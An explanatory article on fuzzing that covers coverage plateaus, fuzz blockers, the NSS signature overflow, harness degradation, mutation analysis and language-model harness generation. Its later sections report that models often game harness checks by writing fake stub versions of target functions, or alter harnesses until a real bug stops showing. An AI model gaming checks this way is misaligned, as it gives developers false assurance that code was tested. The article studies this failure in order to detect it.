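Even with good seeds and an exact description of the format, a fuzzer eventually stops reaching new code, a stage testers call a coverage plateau. The organisers of a 2023 fuzzing competition ran each entry on libpng at least 20 times for 23 hours, and coverage had levelled off within 14 hours for most entries. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reports similar coverage curves for other programs.

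A flat curve doesn't show what stopped the fuzzer. A condition that takes fifty days of blind guessing to satisfy, like the toy parser's signature check, looks the same on a one-day graph as a condition that no file can satisfy.

### From a flat curve to a cause

To find the cause, a tester can work through these steps:

1. Run every input the fuzzer has kept and open the coverage report, which shows which lines of the source code ran.
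2. Compare the report with the call graph, and pick the largest region that the harness could reach but that never ran.
3. Find the condition that guards this region.
4. Ask why the condition is never true. If it depends on a variable, find where the program sets that variable and ask again, until the answer is something the tester can change.
5. Make the change, restart the fuzzer and check that the region now runs.

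Fuzz Introspector, an open-source tool that reports regularly on OSS-Fuzz projects, helps with the second and third steps. Its *Identify and analyse fuzz blocker* explains how the tool displays, as a long strip, all the calls a harness could lead to. Green marks calls that ran many times, yellow a few times and red never. A long red stretch shows where the fuzzer is missing a lot of code. The tool also lists the conditions that block the fuzzer and ranks them by the complexity of the code behind them, so a condition that guards a whole subsystem comes before one that guards an error message.

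The guide's example is htslib, a library for DNA sequencing data. The second-ranked blocker is a condition that checks whether the program opened a file for writing. It is never true because the harness always opens files for reading.

The ranking depends on the call graph, so it can miss code called through a function pointer, such as the toy parser's extension. The list also shows only the first blocker on each path, and removing it may reveal another.

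### Conditions that no input can satisfy

An input-dependent blocker is a condition that a better input would satisfy. An input-independent blocker depends on something the fuzzed bytes can't change, such as a setting the harness leaves at its default.

Taint tracking helps to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues used LLVM's DataFlowSanitizer, which attaches a label to the input bytes and passes it on to values the program computes from them. If the value in a blocking condition has no label, the input probably doesn't affect it. Suppose the first draft of the toy harness never called *set option*:

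```
if extension_on: ...          always 0, no label
if chunk.type == PLTE: ...    read from the file, labelled
```

The finished harness sets the extension switch from the first byte of the input, so the first condition also depends on the input. Whether a blocker is input-independent therefore depends on the harness as well as the library, and a tester can often remove such a blocker by letting the input control the missing choice.

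Taint tracking misses some dependencies on the input and reports others that don't exist. For example, a program might set a flag to 1 whenever the first input byte is 7. A tracker that follows only copies and calculations misses this dependency because the value assigned to the flag is a constant.

### What six years of fuzzing missed in libpng

A PNG file can contain chunks of types that libpng doesn't recognise, and the library has a function for them, png_handle_unknown. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing libpng for more than six years with several fuzzers, but none of the inputs they had produced ever reached this function. Gao and colleagues traced the cause in three steps:

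1. Why did png_handle_unknown never run? Another function, which decides what to do with unknown chunks, always returned zero.
2. Why did it always return zero? Nobody had told the library which unknown chunks to accept or how to handle them.
3. Why not? An application does this by calling png_set_keep_unknown_chunks, and libpng's only harness never made that call.

Generating more unknown chunks would not have got the fuzzer any further. Adding the call takes some knowledge of the library because its arguments have to be valid. Gao and colleagues removed the blocker more easily with a new harness that used libpng's simplified interface, which has been available since version 1.6.0 and makes the call automatically.

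All 12 of libpng's top blockers were input-independent. Gao and colleagues also studied iGraph, a library for analysing networks. Its 11 harnesses had 132 reported blockers, which came down to 22 after the team removed duplicates. Nine of these were input-independent. The causes in the two libraries included:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed argument | an iGraph harness passes only directed graphs, so code for undirected ones never runs |
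| Missing setting | the libpng harness never turns on conversion from colour to grey |
| Missing repeat | some libpng code runs only if an application initialises the library twice |
| Fixed order of calls | some libpng error handling runs only after calls in an unexpected order |
| Unreachable code | iGraph contains placeholder error handlers that its interface to the language R always replaces |

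Three more iGraph blockers needed extreme inputs, such as a graph with more edges than the library allows. Another three were false alarms because other harnesses already covered the code. Most of the rest guarded code that handles failed memory allocations, which either the input or the system can cause.

Of the 34 blockers in the two libraries, 21 (62%) were input-independent. None involved a checksum or a magic number, which is a fixed value that the program expects in the input. Four years earlier, *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) had named both as common problems for fuzzers.

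Fuzzers have become better at passing comparisons, but they still fail on some. *TEPHRA* (Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler, 2025) tested 31 fuzzers on small generated programs, each containing a single obstacle. Within an hour, libFuzzer passed 64 nested comparisons of strings up to 20 characters long. Only AFL++ with comparison tracing made progress on equality comparisons between floating-point numbers, passing six or seven levels of nesting. Sarafov and colleagues also found a pair of nested floating-point comparisons in ImageMagick that stops every fuzzer OSS-Fuzz uses.

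The 62% comes from a very small study. Gao and colleagues planned to include OpenSSL, but they analysed only 34 of its 156 reported blockers and left them out of the results. Fuzz Introspector sometimes pointed them to the source code of the wrong OpenSSL version, and its call graph seemed to be missing indirect calls. One person did most of the analysis, working four hours a day for three months, and didn't know the code of any of the three libraries beforehand.

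The choice of libraries probably raised the figure too. The team selected projects whose harnesses reached less than 80% of the functions, where missing calls are more likely. The fuzzers had also had years to solve many of the input-dependent conditions. The share of input-independent blockers could be much lower in a new campaign.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Once the tester knows the cause, the remedy is often clear. For the toy parser, the choices might look like this:

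| Code that never runs | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| palette copying | no input has a PLTE chunk | add a seed with a palette, or a dictionary word |
| the extension | the harness never calls *set option* | add the call and let the input control it |
| support for compressed pixels | the build left this feature out | change the build option |
| everything after the checksum test | changed files have wrong checksums | skip the test in a special build, or use a custom mutator |
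| recovery from a failed allocation | memory never runs out | make some allocations fail on purpose |

Morales recommends the last remedy, known as fault injection, for code that handles rare failures, including interrupted reads and missing files.

Skipping a check needs the most care because the special build accepts files that the real library rejects. Suppose the toy library tests each chunk with this function:

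```
check_chunk(chunk, bytes_left):
    if chunk.length + 10 > bytes_left: return error
    if checksum(chunk.type, chunk.payload) != chunk.checksum:
        return error
    return ok
```

The 10 is the total number of bytes in the chunk's length, type and checksum fields. A careful tester disables only the checksum comparison, because making the whole function return "ok", as a hurried tester does, also removes the length test.

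Suppose the hurried tester's build produces two crashes. The first comes from a 785-byte file with 257 palette entries and a wrong checksum. The normal library rejects this file but crashes once the tester corrects the checksum. An attacker could also correct the checksum, so the bug is real.

The second crash comes from a 40-byte file containing a pixel chunk with a declared length of 5,000 bytes, which makes *decode* read past the end of the file. This bug exists only in the special build, because *open* in the normal library rejects the file for its length, whether or not the checksum is correct.

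Testers should therefore correct the checksum in every crashing file and run it again on the unmodified library. Some fuzzers get past an obstacle by reversing a condition in the program, so Sarafov and colleagues likewise counted a success in their experiments only if the same input also worked on the original program.

If the disabled check verified a digital signature, neither the tester nor an attacker can repair the file without the private key. A crash behind such a check may still be worth fixing, but it is less serious.

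### Telling the fuzzer which state matters

Some blockers depend on the input but give the fuzzer no feedback that it is getting closer to passing them. *IJON* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020) lets a person supply that feedback by adding a line or two to the program under test. With these annotations, the fuzzer treats certain values as progress, just as it does when it reaches new code.

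The palette overflow is a good use for one, because AFL stops registering progress at 128 copied entries. A tester could add this line to *read palette*:

```
IJON_MAX(number_of_entries)
```

The fuzzer now keeps any input that has more palette entries than every earlier one. It can gradually increase the number of entries past the limit of 256, provided a custom mutator or a special build takes care of the checksum. The tester only has to know that a large palette might cause trouble, not how big the buffer is.

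Aschermann and colleagues describe three situations in which coverage gives too little guidance. In the first, the tester knows which values matter. Their example is a small game in which each input byte moves a player through a maze. The code has only four branches for the moves, and the fuzzer covers them almost immediately. After that, coverage doesn't distinguish a player near the exit from one stuck at the start. There are 4^100 possible sequences of 100 moves, but the player can reach at most a few hundred positions. If the tester sets the fuzzer to treat every new position as new coverage, the fuzzer can explore the maze one step at a time. KLEE, a tool that tries to calculate the right input from the program's conditions, failed on this version of the maze.

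In the second situation, the important values are spread across the program, but the tester knows which events change them. A network server might accept the messages "hello", "login" and "data". The fuzzer soon covers the code for each, and then gets no feedback for trying them in a different order. The tester can have the program log the types of the messages it handles and report each new sequence of up to four to the fuzzer. There are 120 such sequences with three message types but 168,420 with 20, and saving an input for every one of those could slow the fuzzer down badly.

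AFL++ has an automatic option that records the last few blocks of code executed along with the current one. This captures some differences in order, but handling one message can involve thousands of blocks, so a record of two or four blocks won't usually reach back to the previous message.

In the third situation, the program has no useful intermediate value, so the tester has to create one. The binutils, a set of tools for program files, often check whether a file has a section with a particular name, such as ".bootloader". They first convert the name to a number (a hash) and look in the matching part of a table. A name with one wrong letter usually has a different hash, so the program never compares it with the right name, and the fuzzer gets no feedback that it was close. A person can see that the code is checking whether any section has this name, and add a direct comparison that gives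 the fuzzer feedback for each correct letter. Aschermann and colleagues found more than 500 similar lookups in the binutils. A dictionary containing the names might also help with these.

IJON's developers recommend running the annotated program in a separate, temporary session. Their code repository, RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, explains that ordinary fuzzers running alongside this session pick up the inputs that solve the problem and ignore the many intermediate ones.

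With IJON, AFL could play and complete levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. It also found new security problems and some that had previously required a detailed grammar to find. Aschermann and colleagues knew their tool well and chose suitable annotations, so these results don't show how easily an ordinary tester would find the right line to add. AFL++ now supports IJON annotations, and Docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1* includes a maze example for Rust programs.

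Morales uses a related method that he calls value coverage. His example is a web server that contains this calculation:

```
size = content_length / (4312 - padding)
```

The client chooses the padding, and a value of 4312 makes the server divide by zero. The fuzzer had run this function 1,910 times without finding the bug. Every padding value leads to the same code, so edge coverage did not guide the fuzzer toward trying more of them.

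Morales adds a function that sorts the padding into ranges and runs a different branch for each, so a value in a new range reaches new code. Narrow ranges guide the fuzzer more precisely but create more branches. If each range holds 1,000 values, the fuzzer still has to find the one fatal value among them after it reaches the right range.

Because of the extra branches, Morales applies this only to what he calls "strategic" variables, which the input controls directly and which affect a critical operation. He says that choosing them mostly comes down to experience, though experience wasn't strictly necessary in this case. Comparison tracing wouldn't help because the program never compares the padding with 4312, but libFuzzer can also track the values used in divisions, which GitHub says would work for the example. Morales objects that testers can limit this tracking to particular files or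 functions but not to particular variables. He wrote his own compiler extension to make that possible.

### Searching for the missing call

The libpng study took more than 260 hours, which few projects could spare. Some of the same researchers later built a tool to speed up the work, as Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2025), in *InsightQL*, describe. It is based on CodeQL, which turns a program's source code into a database that people can search. InsightQL adds a record of the values that variables take during fuzzing. The user right-clicks on a variable in a blocking condition and chooses one of three queries:

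- Does the input affect this variable? The tool first looks for a connection in the source code. If it finds none, it looks for a pattern in the recorded values. For example, two pointers that always hold the same address are probably connected.
- Which values has the variable taken? If the fuzzer never gets close to the required value, the user may decide to turn on comparison tracing or try another method.
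- Which function call is missing? The tool looks for functions that would set the required option but that the harness never calls.

In the toy parser, the third query could lead the user from the blocked extension to *set option*, but the user would still have to add the call and choose its arguments.

The team tried InsightQL on 14 libraries from a standard fuzzing benchmark. The table shows some of the results. "Missing call or argument" counts the blockers that matched the third query's patterns, and the last column gives the increase in line coverage after 24 hours of fuzzing with the improved harness.

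| Library | Blockers | Input-dependent | Missing call or argument | Solved | Coverage gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 23 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 13.9 |
| FreeType | 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10.2 |
| Little CMS | 17 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Mbed TLS | 35 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| libxml2 | 94 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenH264 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 14 | 295 | 102 | 36 | 29 | |

Coverage rose in six libraries but not in seven others. The tool failed on the last library because that library's build was complicated. The new harnesses also exposed two bugs in FreeType, one previously unknown.

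These results make libpng look unusual, so the earlier finding that most top blockers are input-independent may not hold for other libraries. Libpng accounts for 16 of the 29 solved blockers. In the full set of 295, the tool identified far more input-dependent blockers than missing calls or arguments, but it left more than half unclassified, so the true proportions are unknown. For OpenH264, a video library, all ten blockers depended on the input.

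On libpng, the tool found 17 missing settings, whereas the researchers had earlier found six by hand. Line coverage reached 53.7%, compared with 47.8% for the manually improved harness and 39.8% for the original. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because the same lead researcher had spent months studying libpng's blockers before using it.

InsightQL also needs manual work beyond its right-click menu. For 49 of the 71 input-dependent blockers that it identified from the source code alone, the team first had to mark by hand where the fuzzed data entered the library. The tool's only user study had two participants, both co-authors. The one who hadn't built the tool took 29% longer to work with its queries and about twice as long to set up the fuzzer. InsightQL can't yet diagnose blockers that need a repeated call, a different order of calls or a change to the build.

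## Judging a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing

Suppose a tester has removed the blockers in the toy parser, and the fuzzer then runs for a month without a crash. Either the parser has no bug that fuzzing can detect, or it has one and the campaign missed it. To tell which is more likely, the tester needs to know how good the campaign was at finding bugs. Let *p* be the chance, before fuzzing, that the parser contains a serious bug, and *d* the chance that the campaign would have found it:

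```
chance of a bug after silence = p(1 - d) / (1 - pd)

with p = 50%:   d = 90%   ->    9%
                d = 50%   ->   33%
                d =  9%   ->   48%
                d =  0%   ->   50%
```

The 50% is invented, and nobody knows *d* exactly, but the last line holds for any *p*. If the campaign could not have found the bug, a month without findings is no evidence that the bug isn't there.

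### The signature overflow in NSS

Ormandy (2021), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, describes a case like this in NSS, Mozilla's encryption library. When NSS verifies a digital signature, it copies the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer, which is large enough for a 16,384-bit RSA key. It first checks that the signature is the right length for the signer's key, but not that it fits the buffer. An attacker can supply both the key and the signature, so an oversized pair passes the check and the copy overwrites the memory after the buffer. That memory includes a pointer to a table of function addresses, and NSS uses the pointer immediately.

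The key and signature don't have to be genuine, because the copy happens before NSS does the mathematics to check the signature. A few kilobytes of the letter A will work, as long as the surrounding ASN.1 encoding is well-formed. Mozilla (2021) rated the bug critical. Firefox was not affected, but other programs that use NSS to check signatures, such as Thunderbird and LibreOffice, were at risk.

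The original code dates from 2003, and a reorganisation in 2012 made the mistake exploitable. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla fuzzed it separately and built it with AddressSanitizer every night. Chrome's developers ran their own fuzzers on it until 2015. Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for bugs in source code, had been checking it since 2008. According to Ormandy, the tests covered the vulnerable code, the corpora contained relevant inputs, and Mozilla had a mutator that could lengthen the right fields.

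He also calls the bug a textbook overflow that AddressSanitizer easily detects, which is true of all but the smallest overflows. The buffer sits inside a larger structure, and the redzone begins only where that structure ends. The structure's published definition implies that the fields after the buffer take up about 56 bytes on a 64-bit machine, so a signature longer than about 2,104 bytes would reach the redzone.

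### Why years of fuzzing missed it

Ormandy blames three things: the harnesses, a limit on input size, and the way OSS-Fuzz reported coverage.

Mozilla fuzzed each part of NSS separately. One harness tested the decoder that turns ASN.1 data into objects such as public keys, but it discarded each object immediately. The harness might well have produced an oversized key, but it never used a key to verify a signature. Ormandy recommends that the harness pass each object to some of the functions that normally use it.

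Mozilla also limited fuzzed inputs to 10,000 bytes. Ormandy lists this as a cause, but the limit alone would not have excluded the bug, as a calculation from his demonstration shows:

```
key:        16,384 + 32 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 16,608 bits = 2,076 bytes
signature:  same length as the key                   = 2,076 bytes
together:                                              4,152 bytes
limit:                                                10,000 bytes
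```

A self-signed certificate holds the key and the signature, plus names, dates and encoding that usually add a few hundred bytes. The whole file would be less than half the limit, even with the slightly longer signature that AddressSanitizer needs.

The limit could still hide other bugs, since many structures in NSS can be larger than 10,000 bytes. Ormandy suggests raising it to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a server can present when setting up an encrypted TLS connection. A bug that needs a larger object can't be triggered over TLS, which makes it less serious. Mozilla now tells developers to set this limit for new NSS harnesses.

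The coverage report hid the problem because OSS-Fuzz combined the results of all the harnesses. One of them tests a TLS server and does run the code that verifies certificates, but the certificates are fixed in the harness, and the fuzzer changes only the messages around them. The same thing could happen with two harnesses for the toy parser:

| Harness | Where the palette comes from | Runs *read palette* | Can trigger the overflow |
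|---|---|---|---|
| opens and closes a fuzzed file | the fuzzer | no | no |
| decodes a fixed image with fuzzed settings | a 16-entry palette in the harness | yes | no |
| combined report | | yes | |

No single harness both gets fuzzed data to the parser and runs *read palette*. A separate report for each harness would show this, but the combined report shows only that each happens in some harness.

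### How Ormandy found the bug

Ormandy was trying out two ideas of his own, one of which was stack coverage. It records the chain of function calls that led to the current point in the program. His example is a program that accepts several commands. The command *foo* fills a buffer using a length from the input, and *bar* calls the same code with a safe length. Running *bar* covers everything that *foo* covers, so a minimiser discards the input with *foo*, even though only that input can overflow the buffer. The two commands produce different chains of calls, so a fuzzer with stack coverage keeps both inputs.

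His other idea, object isolation, requires some knowledge of the format. ASN.1 data consists of records such as integers and sequences. When an input produced a new chain of calls, his fuzzer cut out the record responsible and inserted it into other data. He had to know how to separate one record from the next to build this, and two colleagues from Chrome answered his questions about the encoding.

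He doubts that the discovery vindicates either idea, and sees no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing couldn't have found the bug earlier. He didn't test this by running a simple fuzzer on a harness that verifies signatures. The one real difficulty for such a fuzzer would have been lengthening the key and the signature by the same amount, since their lengths have to match. One seed with an oversized key would have solved that. The existing harnesses could have run indefinitely without finding the bug.

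### Harnesses that lose coverage

A harness that once tested the right code can also stop doing so as the project changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz over eight years. It compared 9,609 versions of their harnesses and measured how coverage changed from one update to the next.

On average, coverage hardly changed. The rate of bugs found per changed line of code also stayed fairly stable after an initial burst, even when nobody updated the harness. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew with time.

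These averages leave out harnesses that stopped building. Across the 342 projects, 18% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. The results therefore show that harnesses usually keep their coverage as long as they still build.

Görz and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.65 between how often projects updated their harnesses and how many bugs they found. But both are rates per changed line of code, and dividing two unrelated numbers by the same third number can make them look related. A comparison of the week before each update with the week after is better evidence, and it showed a small but clear rise in the rate of bugs found.

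To find out why coverage drops, two members of the team examined 322 cases by hand:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete measurement or a very small corpus | 158 | a harness for the Sudo program went from about 12,000 inputs to 21 |
| outside code added to the report | 47 | a 255-line project suddenly included 42,000 lines from two libraries |
| new features that the harnesses don't cover | 29 | the compiler for the Solidity language grew through many small additions |
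| some harnesses no longer build | 27 | cURL |
| compiler no longer removes unused code | 23 | the total number of lines rises, so the percentage falls |
| mistake in a harness update | 12 | a simplified harness for Little CMS covered less code |
| stricter checks in the program | 4 | open62541, a communications library, began to stop early at one type of message |
| other or unclear | 22 | |

Nearly half the cases involved the corpus or its measurement. If a coverage run used too much memory or time, OSS-Fuzz ignored the error and published the partial result as if it were complete. Adding outside code can also lower the coverage percentage without making the fuzzing worse. So a fall in coverage is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a harness has degraded.

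A high coverage percentage can be just as misleading. Suppose the toy parser's seeds cover 80% of the code, but the checksum test rejects every file the fuzzer changes. The report will show 80% every day, even though the fuzzer tests nothing beyond the seeds. An engineer can spot the problem by checking the size of the corpus, which will barely grow.

cURL, a widely used program and library for transferring files, lost most of its fuzzing for about a year. Near the end of 2022, a team of outside consultants had been improving its harnesses. According to Trail of Bits' *How we applied advanced fuzzing techniques to cURL* (2024), they doubled the line coverage of the code that remembers which websites require encryption, by setting certain options and adding seeds. At about the same time, OpenSSL stopped building in cURL's OSS-Fuzz set-up, and some of the harnesses went with it. Others still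 built, so fuzzing continued and the developers didn't notice the loss. Trail of Bits' *cURL HTTP3* (2023), a review from that December, lists the silent drop in coverage as one of its two findings. The developers fixed the build in early 2024.

Görz and colleagues have since added warnings to Fuzz Introspector for harnesses that disappear, coverage that falls more than 5% below its highest value in the past 30 days, and errors during measurement. By the end of July 2025, 38 of the 179 projects it could analyse had at least one warning. The warnings appear on a web page, so they help only if a maintainer looks at it.

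### Which gaps matter

Even a healthy campaign leaves code untested. Morales of GitHub aims for more than 90% coverage before he tries more advanced methods, a threshold based on his own experience. Only about a third of the projects that Görz and colleagues studied had passed 50% coverage. Most testers therefore have to decide which gaps to close first, and the coverage percentage doesn't help them choose because every missing line lowers it equally.

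Brandt, Castelluccio and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, discussed such decisions with Mozilla's developers. They studied gaps in Firefox's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, rather than gaps in the fuzzers' coverage, but many of the developers' reasons apply to both. The team used a fuzzer to generate web pages that reached untested code, and filed 13 reports asking developers to turn these pages into proper tests. Six reports got no reply. In the others, developers mostly discussed whether the code was worth testing. One saw little value in testing a one-line function that passes a value to another function.

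The team then filtered out one-line gaps and gaps where a function returns early after an error, which removed about 70% of the gaps in the folders they examined. They asked 13 developers about some of the remaining gaps. The developers wanted tests for important edge cases, behaviour that a public standard prescribes, and code that handles memory addresses directly, where mistakes are common. They were less interested in code that rarely runs, had not changed in ten years, or had gone a long time without a bug report.

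The last two reasons are weak where security is concerned. The NSS code had also been in place for years without anyone reporting the overflow. A lack of bug reports is another null result, and its value as evidence depends on whether anyone was in a position to notice the bug.

Some gaps didn't exist, because tests for the code ran in a separate job that the coverage report left out. Others led developers to delete unused code. One gap was in code that could run only if an outside library failed. A developer proposed adding an assertion there that would crash the program during fuzzing if the code ever ran. Adding an assertion takes little effort and tests the belief that code is unreachable, although the code may still be reachable even if the fuzzer never triggers the assertion.

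### Bugs beyond the size and time limits

Some bugs need inputs or running times that ordinary fuzzing rules out. GitHub gives the example of an integer overflow in libxml2 that requires more than two gigabytes of input. AFL limits inputs to one megabyte, and raising the limit that far would make fuzzing far too slow. A single input of that size would also use up libFuzzer's default memory limit.

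A bug in Poppler takes too long to trigger. The library counts how many references point to an object so that it knows when it can free the memory. The counter has 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion additions it returns to zero, and the library may then free an object that is still in use. Kevin Backhouse's demonstration took 12 hours:

```
2^32 additions / 43,200 seconds   = about 99,000 additions a second
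in a run limited to 10 ms         = about 1,000 additions
in a run limited to 1,200 seconds = about 119 million, or 3% of the total
```

GitHub puts the usual time limit for a run at 1 to 10 milliseconds. Even libFuzzer's default limit of 1,200 seconds would end the run long before the counter overflowed.

Morales knows of no effective way to fuzz for such bugs. He recommends analysing the source code with tools, calculating inputs from the program's conditions, or reading the code. A tester who suspects a particular counter could also build the program with that counter reduced to 8 bits, so that it overflows after 256 additions. A crash would show that nothing stops the counter from overflowing, but the tester would still have to work out whether an attacker could reach the real limit.

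GitHub considers the Poppler attack unrealistic because it takes 12 hours, so missing the bug did little harm. But bugs that take a few seconds to trigger can be practical to exploit, and fuzzers with typical time limits miss those too.

### Planting faults

A tester can estimate *d*, the chance that a campaign finds a bug, by putting bugs into a copy of the program and fuzzing it. Suppose the toy library's developers have fixed the palette overflow by rejecting files with more than 256 entries. The tester changes the 256 to 272 in the copy, so that a palette of 257 to 272 entries overflows the buffer again. If the usual campaign doesn't find this bug, then finding nothing in the real library is weak evidence that the palette code is safe.

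Software testers call this method mutation analysis. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) applied it to four fuzzers and seven harnesses. They planted 141,278 faults using 31 kinds of change, such as reversing a condition, deleting a function call or shrinking a memory allocation. A fault counted as detected if an input crashed the faulty program but not the original. To save time, they first fuzzed the original program for 48 hours and ran the resulting inputs on the faulty versions. They then fuzzed each version whose fault remained undetected for another hour, combining faults that were unlikely to interfere with one another.

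AFL++ did best. Out of every 100 planted faults:

| Result | Faults |
|---|---|
| the faulty code never ran | 69 |
| the faulty code ran, but AFL++ did not detect the fault | 22 |
| AFL++ detected the fault | 9 |

The harnesses account for much of the first row. On the networking library libevent, AFL++ reached only 427 of 17,234 faults. If a campaign with that harness found no bugs, that would be almost no evidence about the rest of the library.

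Running the fuzzers for longer made little difference. Görz and colleagues ran each fuzzer for 24 more hours on each of 690 faults that had gone undetected even though the faulty code ran. The fuzzers detected three. The team then examined 100 undetected faults by hand. In 11 cases the change had no effect on what the program did, and in five it could have caused a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that were unlikely to crash it, so finding them takes a better oracle.

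AddressSanitizer raised the share of all planted faults that AFL++ detected only slightly, from 8.8% to 9.1%. AFL++ detected 34% of the faults it reached, up from 28%, but it reached fewer faults, probably because the sanitizer slows the program down.

Many of the planted faults only make a result wrong, which a campaign aimed at memory errors isn't meant to detect, so these figures don't mean that fuzzers miss 91% of real bugs. Still, the kinds of fault resemble real ones. The team looked at 100 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and in 71 cases one of their changes to the fixed code would have brought the vulnerability back.

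Testing one fuzzer in this way took about four years of processor time. A single project can test a random sample of planted faults instead, though the result is less precise. If a campaign detects 30 of 100 planted faults, the true detection rate probably lies between about 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful campaign from one that finds almost nothing, provided the tester plants the kinds of fault that matter for the project.

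### A checklist

Before taking silence as good news, a tester can go through these checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Compare the harnesses that ran last night with a written list of those that should have run. Check that no corpus has suddenly shrunk.
2. Open the coverage report for each harness separately. For each risky function, name a harness that runs it on data the fuzzer controls.
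3. Write down every limit on input size, running time and memory, with the reason for it. "The largest certificate TLS can carry" is a good reason, while a round number with no explanation needs another look.
4. Undo the fixes for a few known bugs in a test build, and run the files that used to trigger them through the current harnesses. If nothing crashes, the harness doesn't reach the bug or the oracle doesn't detect it.
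5. Plant a few dozen faults in the code that matters most, and fuzz for as long as the real campaign does. If a fault's code never runs, work on the harness, the seeds or the blockers. If it runs and nothing crashes, check whether the inputs ever meet the conditions for a failure, and then whether the oracle could detect one.

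## Giving the preparation work to language models

The first programs that wrote harnesses relied on existing code. FUDGE (2019) extracted the relevant calls from programs that used a library, and FuzzGen (2020) worked out from existing code how the calls depended on one another. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods need code they can analyse, and a library's internal functions often have no suitable examples. Copied harnesses also miss library features that the original programs don't use. If the only application that uses the toy parser ignores palettes, a harness extracted from it will call *open*, *decode* and *close* correctly but never reach the bug in *read palette*.

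A language model can also read the library's headers, source code and tests, and write a sequence of calls that no existing program makes.

### The loop around the model

Most current generators put the model inside a loop. For *read palette*, it would go like this:

1. Choose the function to test.
2. Gather context: its declaration, its source code, the header files it needs and examples of other code that calls it.
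3. Have the model draft a harness.
4. Compile the harness together with the library.
5. If that fails, show the model the error message, ask for a repair and compile again.
6. Fuzz for 30 to 60 seconds and check that the harness calls the function, doesn't crash and gains coverage. If it fails a check, return to step 5.
7. Fuzz for longer, and sort any crashes into library bugs and harness mistakes.

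Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen works this way, one function at a time, using context from Fuzz Introspector. According to Sheng and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz-Gen found a vulnerability in OpenSSL in 2024.

Yang and colleagues measured how much context matters by having four models write harnesses for 85 functions from 29 C projects. Given little more than a function's declaration, the models succeeded on 42 to 50 functions. Adding header files and examples of calls raised that to between 57 and 67, while adding header files and the function's source code raised it to between 53 and 60. Existing calls, which FUDGE copied, are therefore still among the most useful things to show a model.

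Yang and colleagues also tested Sherpa, a system from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Sherpa has no fixed steps and leaves the whole job to a coding agent. It produced only nine valid harnesses for the 85 functions. It often couldn't repair a failed build, or wrote a new harness and then ran the project's old one. They concluded that a fixed sequence of steps is more reliable.

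### Passing the checks without testing the library

Suppose the model can't find the header file that declares *read palette*, so the harness won't compile. It can make the error go away by writing the function itself:

```
read_palette(image):          # written by the model
    return an empty palette

harness(data, size):
    image = open(data)
    if image is an error: return
    read_palette(image)
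    close(image)
```

This harness compiles, calls a function with the right name and doesn't crash. Its coverage rises because the fuzzer is exploring *open*. The harness passes every check in step 6, but the library's own *read palette* never runs.

Yang and colleagues found that models do this often. The table shows how many harnesses passed the ordinary checks and how many of those contained a fake function:

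| Model | Passed with minimal context | Fake | Passed with headers and example calls | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 6 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56 | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57 | 13 | 64 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 24 | 70 | 23 |

Better context nearly eliminated the problem for two of the models but made almost no difference for DeepSeek. The team then added a check to reject any harness that defines a function with the target's name. With the check in place and minimal context, GPT-5-Mini's genuine successes rose from 46 to 49, because the model had to keep trying after a rejection.

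A harness can also be free of fake functions and still fail to test its target. When Sheng and colleagues switched off the part of their generator that runs inputs designed to expose faults, 12 of 100 harnesses no longer reached their target functions, though all 12 compiled and ran. Higher coverage doesn't prove that a harness is correct, because illegal calls can also raise coverage.

The rule against crashes can also reject a correct harness because it finds a real bug in its first minute. The model may then change the harness until it no longer finds the bug. To avoid this, the generator has to identify the cause of each crash before it prompts the model for a repair.

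### HarnessAgent

Yang and colleagues built these lessons into HarnessAgent, first described in December 2025. The model can search the project for a function's definition, its callers, or the functions that create and destroy a data structure. Another part of the system sorts compilation errors. If the compiler can't find a header file, for example, HarnessAgent corrects the search path in the build settings, because changing the harness wouldn't help.

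HarnessAgent was tested on 243 functions, each from a different project, using GPT-5-Mini. Within three attempts, it produced a valid harness for 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions, although one passage in the paper gives 82% and 76%. The best earlier system reached 69% and 64%. Each successful harness cost about 21 cents. In an hour of fuzzing, 75% of HarnessAgent's harnesses increased coverage inside the target function, while one in eight never reached that function.

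The team then ran HarnessAgent on 11 widely used libraries. A model scored the libraries' functions for relevance to security, and the system selected 2,261 of them, wrote working harnesses for 1,854 and fuzzed each for an hour. It found 15 real bugs, 11 of which maintainers had fixed by the time the paper appeared, and raised 43 false alarms. In libtiff, it found one real bug and raised 11 false alarms.

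Many of the false alarms came from harnesses that called an internal function before the library was in the state the function expects. Other harnesses freed memory that the library still owned, or passed a wrong buffer size. Yang and colleagues name two obstacles to running such a system without people. One is telling real bugs from false alarms, and the other is cost, which would grow quickly on a project with thousands of functions.

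### Following the data through a library

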